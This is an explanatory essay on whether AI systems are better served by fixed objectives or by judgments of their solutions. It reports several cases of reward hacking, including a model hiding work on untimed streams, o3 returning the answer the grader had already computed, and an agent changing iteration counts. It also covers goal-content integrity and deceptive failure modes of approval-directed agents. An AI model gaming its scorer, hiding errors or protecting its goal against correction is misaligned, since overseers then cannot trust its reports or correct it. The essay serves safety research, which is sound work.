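# Should AI systems pursue fixed goals or be guided by judgments of their solutions?

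## What can be scored, who scores it, and when

An AI system built to do a job needs some standard of success. Its designer can write an objective function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes, and have the system make that number as large as possible. Or the system can propose solutions (answers, plans or actions) for an evaluator to score by judgment. The evaluator may be a person, a trained model, or a person helped by models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that a written objective tries to capture an informal intention in formal terms. A capable system can satisfy those terms while missing the intention. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) traces part of the difficulty to users, who often understand the task only implicitly and so can't fully specify it. Scoring by judgment can also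 fail, because evaluators make mistakes and can be fooled by a persuasive wrong answer.

Speeding up a computer program makes a useful test case, because the thing everybody wants, less running time, is so easy to measure. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, has reproduced a test of this kind, in which an AI agent must shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model. The objective amounts to this:

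minimise log *T*, subject to Σ|*wᵢ* − *wᵢ*\*| < 5.3

Here *T* is the number of seconds the script takes, *wᵢ* are the weights (the internal numbers) of the model it produces, and *wᵢ*\* are the weights of a reference model. The goal is for the script to run fast and produce nearly the same model as the reference. BlueDot notes that a script can meet this goal by copying the reference weights, without doing any training.

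A designer who distrusts the formula could instead have an engineer rate each proposed change. She could also leave the standard unspecified and have the system work out what she wants, perhaps by observing which changes she keeps or by asking her whether memory use matters too.

### Reward, and how it goes wrong

Current AI systems usually learn from scores through reinforcement learning. The system follows a policy, which maps what it has observed so far to what it does next. After one or more actions, it receives a single number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make behaviour that preceded high rewards more likely. For a language model, the action is typically the response it writes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, draws several responses to the same prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and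 divides by the group's spread. It then makes responses that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Because only relative scores within the group matter, a scorer that marks every response 0.2 too low doesn't change the training, but one that ranks a broken program above a working one trains the model in the wrong direction.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a clear example. Its developers trained a model to write faster code for graphics chips and rewarded measured speed. The model learned to put work on extra parallel queues, called streams, that the timer did not wait for. In the initial set-up, 82 of 250 generated programs did this, which made the overall speed-up appear to be 18 times.

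The timer in that case ran as its programmers wrote it. In tampering, by contrast, the system raises its score by altering the process that produces the score, including the people who give feedback. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) quotes an agent that planned to change the number of iterations because this would improve the reported speed-up without making the code substantially faster. Amodei and colleagues had already worried that an agent might coerce or harm the person who provides its reward. Speed is easy to measure, but in Thaman's tests of 13 models, performance optimisation still drew the most reward hacking overall of four kinds of work, with rates from zero for two Claude models to 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

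Counting cases of reward hacking requires a second, better measure. *SpecBench* (2026) labels a change to a program as reward hacking when it improves a public metric, which the agent can see, without improving a private one. This works well for running time, but for the quality of an essay or a plan, the only private metric may be a slower, more careful judgment.

### Four separate decisions

Arguments about objectives and judgments often fail to separate four decisions: what gets scored, who or what scores it, whether anyone can revise the standard later, and whether the score is only used to train the system or is also the trained system's goal.

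An evaluator can score outcomes, plans or actions. For the slow script, the outcome is the running time after the change, the plan might be a paragraph proposing to cache some data, and an action is a single edit or command. Nobody can measure an outcome before it happens, whereas a reviewer of plans can stop a bad edit before it runs but has to predict its effects. Leike and colleagues favoured scoring outcomes, on the assumption that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. They conceded that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, though asking for an explanation along with the answer tends to make it hold again. Scoring only results also spares the user the credit assignment problem, which is working out which of many actions led to success.

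Any kind of scorer can be paired with any kind of target. A rule can score an action, for example by rejecting any edit that touches the benchmark script, and a person can score an outcome. It also helps to distinguish the evaluator from the overseer, the person or group whose judgment the evaluator should express. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) describe the gap between the two as a hierarchy. An imaginary oracle whose verdicts are always correct is at the top, followed by three expensive frontier models that served as reference judges, and then the cheaper models that supplied the rewards in training. The reason for this arrangement is cost. Grading 1,000 tasks from a medical benchmark cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference judge, and 45 cents with the small open model Gemma 4 26B under a lighter grading procedure. Two human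 experts spot-checked 50 of the Opus verdicts and found no errors, which is reassuring, though Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small.

Engineers do revise written rules, typically after something has gone wrong. The developers of *CUDA-L1* concluded that nobody can anticipate such hacks before training, and they corrected their timer so that it waits for every stream. In a stricter sense, an objective is fixed only if no later feedback changes it. Amodei and colleagues considered learning a reward function ahead of time and then freezing it, which keeps the agent from influencing it but also rules out further learning. In the scheme of Leike and colleagues, the user keeps giving feedback while the agent trains, so the standard can improve, but the agent may still be able to influence that feedback. Whether the system accepts revision is a separate issue. *AGI Safety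 Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes value specification (getting the system to work towards the right goals) from corrigibility (whether it cooperates when people try to fix a mistake in its design).

A reward shapes a system during training, but the trained system does not necessarily want reward. Halberstadt (2021) illustrates this in *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim* with GPT-3, a language model whose training scored it on predicting how a text continues. If accurate prediction were its aim, a vastly more capable version might hack the internet and make every article identical. Halberstadt thinks this unlikely, because clumsy early attempts at hacking would not have improved any predictions, so training would not have reinforced them. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that want sex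 and use birth control. A trained system might have no goals at all, or it might have goals that merely happened to score well in the past. In the second case, even a perfect evaluation function would not guarantee a good aim. Everitt and colleagues report a related view from Eric Drexler, who holds that even a very general AI need not be an agent that plans towards a goal.

Evidence from actual models is suggestive but hard to interpret. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's model o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems. Asked to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, o3 searched the running program for the answer the grader had already computed and returned it. When METR then asked whether such a plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, which involved speeding up a script,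 instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. Yet o3 received no reward during any of these tests, and METR infers that it learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over. The results fit equally well with a habit triggered by settings similar to training and with a learned goal of getting high scores.

### How developers set rewards today

Three methods account for much of the training that follows a language model's first pass through its text data.

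| Method | What gets scored | What scores it | How the standard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | Usually the final answer, or the result of running it | A rule, such as a unit test or a match with a known answer | Engineers patch the rule |
| Reward model | A response or a stretch of behaviour | A model trained to predict human ratings | People judge new outputs and developers retrain the model |
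| Rubric | A response, one criterion at a time | A language model that applies a written list | Someone edits the list or replaces the judge |

Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code. Reward models can score nearly anything people can compare, so developers turned to them for helpfulness and tone, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that reward models apply broadly but need human preference data and can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but require outcomes that a machine can check. Even a verifiable reward can be consistent but wrong, as when the timer in *CUDA-L1* consistently mismeasured a third of the programs.

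Rubrics try to get some of both. Plesner and colleagues use a common scoring formula, in which each criterion *j* has a weight *wⱼ* and the judge returns a verdict *vⱼ* of 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

reward = Σ *wⱼvⱼ* ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric for the slow script gives 6 points for doubling the speed, 6 for leaving the output unchanged, 3 for explaining the change, and −10 for editing the benchmark. A solution that honestly meets the first two criteria but doesn't explain the change earns 12/15, or 0.8. The same solution with an edited benchmark earns 2/15, or about 0.13. If the judge overlooks the edit, the reward is again 0.8. The rubric makes the standard explicit, but the reward still depends on the judge's verdicts.

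Developers seldom rely on one method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, with a language model that judges responses using rubrics. The model being trained is also the judge, so it learns to answer and to assess at the same time. Judges can also protect rule-based scores from cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for graphics-chip code, scores measured speed in a sandbox that checks for interference with the timing, and a language model also reads every submission before it runs. The post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports a similar arrangement for program speed-ups. After people had checked hundreds of GPT-5's findings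 by hand, GPT-5 examined each solution several times, and a majority vote decided whether it was a hack. On average, about 30% of a model's solutions were labeled as hacks.

So a written objective and a judgment differ less in practice than in the debate, and less still once training starts. In the set-up of Plesner and colleagues, the algorithm searches for the model parameters that maximize the expected reward, and the model can affect that reward only through the judge's verdicts. True quality does not appear in the formula, so the judge's output has become the objective function. METR expects the same problem here as with automatic scoring, namely that models learn to convince the judge that a response is good. Training can also fail when the judge seems accurate. When Plesner and colleagues had the open model Qwen3 8B grade its own training, the trained model scored below the untrained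 one, even though Qwen3 8B's verdicts agreed fairly well with those of the reference judges (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.76). They do not establish why. *DeepSeek-V4* claims very robust scoring for a model that judges itself, but DeepSeek also trains the judging ability, so the two results need not conflict.

A system can maximise a judgment without being trained on it. The agent in *SpecBench* spends 100 steps proposing edits, running the public evaluation and selecting among the candidates. This optimises the code for the score while the model's weights stay the same. An engineer who accepts or rejects one proposed change exerts very little optimisation pressure. But if the system drafts a thousand changes and submits the one she would rate highest, it is using her rating as an objective function.

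### The four positions

Some hold that designers should write the objective in advance and have the system optimise it as written. Others would build an approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate highest on reflection. A third group would have the system start without knowing the objective and learn what people want from what they do and say. The researcher Alex Turner argues that designers should avoid making the system aim at any evaluation, whether it comes from a formula or a person.

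## The case for a fixed objective, and how written objectives go wrong

A written objective has several advantages over a judge. Anyone can read a unit test and see what a program must do to pass. The test gives the same program the same result every time, as long as the machine it runs on stays the same. A confident explanation might win over a tired reviewer, but it doesn't change the test result. The test also doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so the ten-thousandth submission gets the same check as the first. This matters for reinforcement learning, which needs thousands of scores.

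A rule that scores outcomes can also reward work that its designer couldn't do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer but rewards a system for curing it. Their paper mostly warns about such objectives, but they also think the promise of very capable AI depends on them.

Chess is an ideal case for a fixed objective because everything that matters in the game can be written in one line. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), assign 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one and 0 to everything else. The queen needs no points of its own, because a player protects it only to help win the game.

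Formal mathematics comes close to this. A mathematician states a theorem in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a permitted rule. Harder optimisation does no damage here, because a strange proof that passes is still a proof. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk by the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grants that people know how to use a powerful optimiser to prove theorems, but denies that they know how to use one safely to put a strawberry on a plate. A proof checker can't establish whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Somebody still has to read the statement, though that is usually much less work than reading the proof.

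Well-tested code is the other favourable case, and it is useful to nearly everyone. Real programming tasks with a set of tests give developers a fixed way to measure progress. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks, the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The later models faced the same tests as the earlier ones, so more generous grading can't explain the rise, but the tests themselves turned out to be flawed.

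### What OpenAI found in the coding tests

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, builds each task from an issue (a bug report or a request) that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. The change succeeds if the code now passes the tests it failed before and still passes the ones it passed before. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and released 500 that looked sound as SWE-bench Verified.

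OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one particular implementation, so correct programs written another way failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

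One of these tasks was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. Another task came from a change that fixed three problems in a root-finding function. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

OpenAI picked the problems that were hardest for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems have no flaws, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are flawed.

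A model that remembered a project's history could also pass tasks that a better programmer without that memory would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Investigator agents judged 200 tasks broken, with a researcher making the final decision, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Many of the faults were the familiar ones of tests that were too strict and descriptions that omitted or misstated what the tests required.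 But some tests were so lax that they would pass an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

These figures make the 80.3% pass rate look odd. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model fails fewer than 20% of all tasks, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests would account for some of those passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

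These findings partly support the case for written objectives. Engineers could find the faults by reading the tests, and they can state each one exactly, which no one can do with the weights of a reward model. Developers also wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to evaluate models, and OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experienced developers build for that purpose. But expert reviewers missed these faults in 2024, even with three reviews per problem, and finding them took a lot of human judgment. The judges didn't fully agree either, since the engineers' labels on SWE-bench Pro overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

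### Variables left out of the objective

A lax test is a small example of a more general problem, in which the objective ignores something its author cares about. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a strong optimiser will often drive the others to extreme values. The objective doesn't penalise those changes, so the system can make any that help it score higher.

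Suppose a system must split ten units between a good *a*, which the objective measures, and a good *b*, which it doesn't. Maximising *a* means giving it all ten units. How much this costs depends on how the two goods combine in the designer's true preferences:

| *a* | *b* | True value if √*a* + √*b* | True value if *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 16 |
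| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |

Compared with the best split, the loss is about 29% with the square roots, where each good is worth something without the other. It is total with the product, where neither is worth anything alone, as with the speed and the correctness of a program. The fault is easy to miss because, as the table shows, a system that starts at 2 and 8 makes things better for its first three units of progress, so early results would seem to support the objective. Over-optimisation, which means pushing an imperfect score so far that true quality stops rising or falls, begins only after that.

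MIRI illustrates the problem with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, whose objective is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it's empty. Its owner also cares about other outcomes, and might score a flooded workshop at −10 and a death at −1,000,000. Adding those terms would help, but maximising an expected score creates a further problem. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will use any spare resources to raise that probability slightly, so a goal that looks modest calls for unlimited effort.

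Filling in an objective's missing terms may not be enough to make it safe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reviews the formal work on this problem. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified conditions under which every objective that omits one attribute of human value leads to catastrophe. Neth objected in 2026 that a designer might instead write an objective that covers every attribute in a simplified way. Cross and colleagues derive a condition under which such objectives can be catastrophic too.

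They also ask how accurate an objective must be before it is safe to optimise without limit. In their example, a system controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate three of the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, 0. An objective that copies the first three ratings but gives the collision 1.0 is wrong about only one setting, yet a strong optimiser will choose the crash. They prove that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, one wrong rating can be enough to lead to the worst result, however many states there are. Perfect states give some protection, because the objective must mark down all of them and mark up a terrible one before it can lead to the worst result. With 100 states, 20 of them perfect, that takes at least 21 wrong ratings.

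The theorem shows what errors could pass a check on accuracy, but not that training tends to produce them, and an engineer would probably notice a formula that ranks a train crash first. Cross and colleagues would answer that the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. They favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which picks an action from the top fraction of candidates instead of always picking the best one.

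Written objectives can also have faults other than omission. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) repeats a classification of these faults by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, which fits the slow script from the previous section. An objective for the script might give memory use far too little weight, count processor instructions as a stand-in for running time, or measure the right thing over too narrow a range, for instance by timing the script only on small inputs.

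Some objectives are wrong because the person writing them misunderstands how the system will act. According to *Expectation Alignment* (2024), people propose the objective they believe will lead to the behaviour they expect. In one example, a person has misunderstood what some buttons do, and no objective would both produce the outcome she wants and look correct to her.

### Means mistaken for ends

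An objective can also go wrong by including too much. Systems learn slowly if they are rewarded only when the job is finished, so designers often add rewards for steps along the way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can ruin the result.

The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success leads to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there the system can move to the goal, where the reward is a large number *M*, and then it returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of ε(*M* − 1) ÷ (1 + 2ε) per step. If ε is 0.01 and *M* is 100, the average is about 0.97.

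Now suppose the written objective gives the intermediate state 1 point, a hundredth of the final prize, although its true reward is −1. A system that stays there collects 1 point per step. Moving on would average only 0.99, because each trip to the goal is followed by a long wait in the common state. So the system stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst result available.

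The general result concerns the difference between reward, which is what a state is worth in itself, and value, which includes everything it is expected to lead to. Marklund and colleagues treat the mistaken objective as a blend of the two:

mistaken objective = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Here β is the degree of confusion, and rescaling the objective or adding a constant to it changes nothing. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, optimising the blend gives the worst possible average once *M* is large enough and ε small enough. When the confusion is slighter, the goal has to be rarer and more rewarding for the confusion to do this much harm. They acknowledge that the theorem covers only this example and that real objectives are unlikely to be exact blends, but they expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding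 state is easy to repeat.

Some real cases look like this. In a boat-racing game whose designers wanted fast laps, the agent received points for hitting targets on the course, and it learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the race. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player climbs a ladder to reach a key, another agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

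The agent on the ladder learned its reward function from human judgments, so using them in place of a written formula doesn't remove the problem. People's choices reflect what they expect to happen next. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. But the usual learning method assumes that choices reflect only the rewards inside the clips people compare. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps but choose with the future in mind, the method recovers value instead of reward.

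In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a partial remedy for hand-written objectives that adds points for progress without changing which policy is best. For learned objectives, Van Roy describes a method that uses the same choices to estimate reward and value separately.

### How much a safe objective would have to contain

An engineer can patch any of these faults after noticing it. Marklund and colleagues ask whether patching could ever be enough for a very capable system in a complicated world. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, whose objective is based on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen because a safety threshold triggers a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The utility could forbid both tricks, but there are too many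 possible tricks to list in advance.

The formal argument assumes a true reward function that depends only on outcomes and takes values between −1 and 1. The designer gives the system a fixed approximation of this function before the system learns about its environment. The system then learns the environment perfectly and chooses whatever policy scores best on the approximation.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two benchmarks. The "contemporary value" is the best that a policy chosen without any information can achieve. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is what people get when a capable system pursues the best objective that carries no information about their preferences. In the situations they have in mind this is close to zero and far below the contemporary value, because a system that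 rearranges the world for an arbitrary purpose is likely to wreck it. They set a safety threshold between the two and call anything below it catastrophic. Their main theorem puts a minimum on the information about the true preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ (1 ÷ *p*) × *D*

In this formula, *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the system could bring about any particular outcome on purpose. *D* measures the gap between the safety threshold and roughly the primordial value, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. Precisely, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one with the threshold as its chance of heads and the other with the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The factor 1 ÷ *p* is there because any single safe outcome may prove unattainable, so the objective has to contain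 a long list of alternatives.

In an invented example where the threshold is 0.5, the second coin's chance of heads is 0.001 and *p* is one in a billion, *D* is about 4 bits, and the bound requires an objective of at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is too long to write by hand but small enough to store on a phone. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on these quantities, which nobody has measured.

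The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning one tells you nothing about another. That is hard to accept, since someone who dislikes one blackout dislikes nearly all blackouts. Marklund and colleagues offer a second version in which outcomes in the same group share a reward, and they argue that the bound barely shrinks if all the outcomes in a group are attainable under the same conditions. This is plausible for small groups of near-identical outcomes, but it seems wrong for a group as broad as "futures without a blackout", because a system can nearly always reach some member of the group even when it can't reach a given one. The main question is probably how far human preferences generalise, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of it to later work.

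Their argument applies to any fixed objective, whoever or whatever produced it. The theorem covers a reward model trained on human choices if its developers freeze it before the system starts to learn about the world. It doesn't cover an objective that people keep correcting, and Marklund and colleagues recommend research on that option. They also recommend limiting optimisation, based on a result they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however little the designer can communicate, some objective combined with some moderate level of optimisation beats the contemporary value. Similarly, the system in the ten-unit example does good until *a* reaches 5. In practice, developers limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour or by stopping its training early. Both methods also limit how useful the model can become.

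Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) later revised their benchmarks in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They compare a system with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and with a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than no robot. In a catastrophe, performance falls much of the way from the first benchmark to the second, which undoes what people have built up. A malicious system could do worse than the second benchmark, which distinguishes it from an indifferent one.

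### Whether advanced systems will have a fixed goal

All of these results assume a system that pursues one objective with all its ability. Critics reply that intelligence doesn't require this. A person can work towards a career for ten years, lose interest and take up something else without becoming less intelligent. A trained model might likewise have many habits that different situations trigger, with no overarching goal. Marklund and colleagues concede part of this argument. They accept that developers usually train a system and then freeze it, and that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimising an objective when people use it. If the critics are right, a badly written objective would produce bad habits, like that of the agent stuck on its ladder, rather than the relentless pursuit of a goal, as with the broom.

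The usual answer is that goals may become fixed as systems grow more coherent. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a small fee for each swap, can make three swaps and end up with what it started with, minus three fees. Such inconsistencies waste resources, so training that rewards results should tend to remove them, and a capable agent might remove them itself. As they disappear, the agent will act more as though it were maximising a single function. It would then have a reason to protect that function, because an agent that judges possible futures by its present goal will usually rate a future in which it has a different goal as worse. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* lists this tendency, called "goal content integrity", among the aims that earlier writers expected a wide range of AI systems to share.

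The argument from coherence supports less than it seems to, because an agent can have consistent preferences on Monday and different, equally consistent ones on Friday. Consistency also barely limits what the preferences can be about. An agent that follows a procedure to the letter is maximising a function that scores 1 for following the procedure and 0 for anything else, and it has no reason to flood the workshop. Researchers also disagree about whether a single number can express every set of preferences. Cross and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Silver and others that reward maximisation can fully describe human preferences, along with two papers from 2023 that dispute this under particular formal definitions.

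The step from coherence to the broom requires a further premise, that training on long and difficult tasks favours systems that care about outcomes in the world over systems that consistently follow a procedure. This is a reasonable guess, since such training usually rewards outcomes, but the theorems don't establish it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when a frozen system would behave as if it had an objective of this kind.

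## The case for judging actions instead of pursuing goals

If intelligence doesn't require a fixed goal, designers can try to build a capable system without one. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent, which doesn't choose its actions by searching for the best future.

### How the agent chooses

The agent estimates how the overseer would rate each possible action, from 0 to 1, if she understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer seldom has to rate anything herself because the agent predicts her judgment. One person can therefore oversee many agents, and the judgments they predict can be far more careful than any she would have time to make.

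An agent that has to speed up the slow script might consider caching some data or copying the reference weights. Copying satisfies the written objective, but an engineer with a few hours to think would rate it near 0, so an agent that predicts her ratings well will cache the data.

The designers also have to tell the agent what approval means, and Christiano considers three cases. In the easy case, the system can assign a probability to any English sentence. The designers ask it about approval in words, and they can bring in a wiser overseer by rewriting the question. In the opposite case, the system handles only exact mathematical statements. Christiano has written formal definitions of approval for it, though he is hesitant about them. The third case is harder still because the system can only learn from examples. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating and records what its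 sensors detect. The overseer can rate any action at any time, including past ones. This case is the closest of the three to how developers train models today, and Christiano later concluded that the design could work with systems that learn from examples.

Choosing by predicted approval is different from trying to receive high ratings. Suppose flattering the overseer would make her raise all her ratings by 0.2, but she would rate a useful action 0.1 higher than the flattery whether or not she had been flattered. An agent that maximises the rating it receives will flatter her, since it gains 0.2 and gives up only 0.1. Christiano's agent compares how she would rate the two actions in the same mood, and takes the useful one because it rates higher in both moods. For this to work, the overseer must also rate some actions that the agent didn't take.

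Christiano later used the term "act-based" for a wider family of agents that serve what the user wants done now. The family includes approval-directed agents, systems that imitate what the user would do, and systems that learn her short-term preferences. It's hard to say where caring about acts turns into caring about outcomes. A chess player, for example, can care about the next move, the safety of a bishop, winning the game, and the respect that winning brings. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a wiki page that collects doubts about the idea, IssaRice quotes Christiano's admission that the key difference from traditional rational agents isn't entirely clear.

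### Why an action may be easier to judge than a future

Someone who rates outcomes for a very powerful agent would need, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe. An overseer who rates actions needs much less. If an agent must pick one of two boxes, and one of them contains a diamond, the overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the agent's evidence, not which box actually holds it. She can do this if she has the same evidence and thinks for at least as long as the agent.

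Under Christiano's basic rule, the overseer should still give a higher rating to the action she expects to have better consequences. A goal-directed agent may act on its own forecast even if every person involved would object, while an approval-directed agent acts only on what the overseer would conclude. This makes the approval-directed agent somewhat less capable. A chess program of this kind plays the moves that its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano's partial remedy is to have her judge smaller choices, such as which lines of play the program explores. If the program made billions of these choices per second, each based on a careful hypothetical judgment, it could play far better than she does.

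Many researchers objected that goals are easier to learn than approval. People leave plenty of evidence about what causes what and about what they want, but little about which of an AI system's decisions they would endorse. Christiano replies in *Learn policies or goals?* with a thought experiment in which you must earn the approval of aliens. You could watch how they behave, infer what they value and help them get it. An approval-directed agent can do the same with people, so it needs only enough ratings to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that bring about what she wants. In some cases approval may be easier to learn than goals. Christiano once wrote a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation, and the rule performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred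 and trained a model to predict his choice.

The alien example also shows how similar the two designs can be, since an agent that infers people's goals and serves them will usually act like a goal-directed one. The two can act differently when the inferred goal is wrong. A goal-directed agent may pursue that goal anyway, whereas Christiano's agent treats it as an approximation and can depart from it if it predicts that people would object. How much this helps depends on whether the agent predicts the objection more accurately than it inferred the goal.

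### Fewer decisions to settle in advance

A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal might never correct it. Christiano adds that designers could lock in a bad theory of decision-making, bad starting beliefs or a bad attitude towards infinite quantities. An approval-directed agent commits designers to much less, because when something unforeseen happens, it does whatever the overseer would most approve of in that situation.

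An approval-directed agent can also help repair its own design. If its overseer would approve, it will look for flaws, and it can change its reasoning, how it makes decisions and even who oversees it. A goal-directed agent would usually protect its goal. Christiano's agent stays approval-directed only as long as the overseer would want it to. Christiano considers this an advantage, and it is one while the overseer has good judgment, but a careless or deceived overseer could approve a replacement for herself that nobody can undo.

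Christiano proposes starting with simple agents and simple overseers and improving both together. An agent could advise the overseer while she rates actions, suggest a better definition of the overseer, or oversee its own more powerful successor. Everitt and colleagues describe later work by Christiano and Ajeya Cotra that arranges such agents in a hierarchy to make the top person's approvals more accurate. Christiano expects the process to go well if the early overseers approve of stronger ones and can tell real improvements from false ones.

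Small steps also keep the hypothetical reflection short. Someone who thought about a question for an extremely long time might stop caring about the real world or become convinced she was living in a simulation. A few hours of thought at a desk under normal conditions would be much less likely to change her values and easier to predict.

### When a mistake is harmless and when it isn't

Christiano argues that his design fails gracefully. If the overseer is apathetic and would rate actions only superficially, the agent will work without much care rather than pursue a distorted version of her values with all its ability. She'll soon notice unless she approves of actions that hide the problem. A system with a wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to conceal the error, because people would fix it. Even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that overseers disapprove of actions that take control away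 from them. If the agent is unsure, it can consult the overseer. Christiano suggests that in high-stakes settings she should sometimes require the agent to ask even when it knows her answer, so that it will also ask when it only believes it knows.

The argument is strongest for vague or low-effort ratings. It is weaker where inaction is dangerous, since an agent that does little would be an annoyance in an office but could kill people if it ran a hospital's ventilators. The argument also assumes that the agent isn't drawn to errors in the ratings, and critics object that choosing the highest-rated of many actions is a way of finding such errors.

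A mistake in specifying the overseer could make the agent deceptive rather than listless. Suppose the designers accidentally specify some other intelligent being with its own aims. That being would have a reason to approve of actions that look sensible to the designers, because otherwise they would notice the mistake and the being would lose its influence. The agent would then deceive the designers on that being's behalf. Christiano thinks this is unlikely because a botched description of a person will probably describe nothing coherent, and he calls the exceptions mostly obscure.

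His exceptions are worrying, however, because he thinks an agent that learns from examples is especially prone to them. One concerns an intruder who gains access to the terminal where the overseer enters her ratings. Suppose the intruder would give 1 to letting him in and 0 to keeping him out, and the overseer would do the reverse. If the agent thinks the intruder will enter the rating with probability *q*, letting him in has an expected rating of *q* and keeping him out has 1 − *q*. Once *q* exceeds one half, the agent lets him in, which makes its prediction come true. In another case, the agent concludes that it is in a simulation and that whoever runs it is trying to manipulate its behaviour. In a third, the simplest explanation of the ratings so far is a program that imitates the overseer in order to influence the agent. The first case is an ordinary security problem, an intruder corrupting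 training data, though the other two sound far-fetched.

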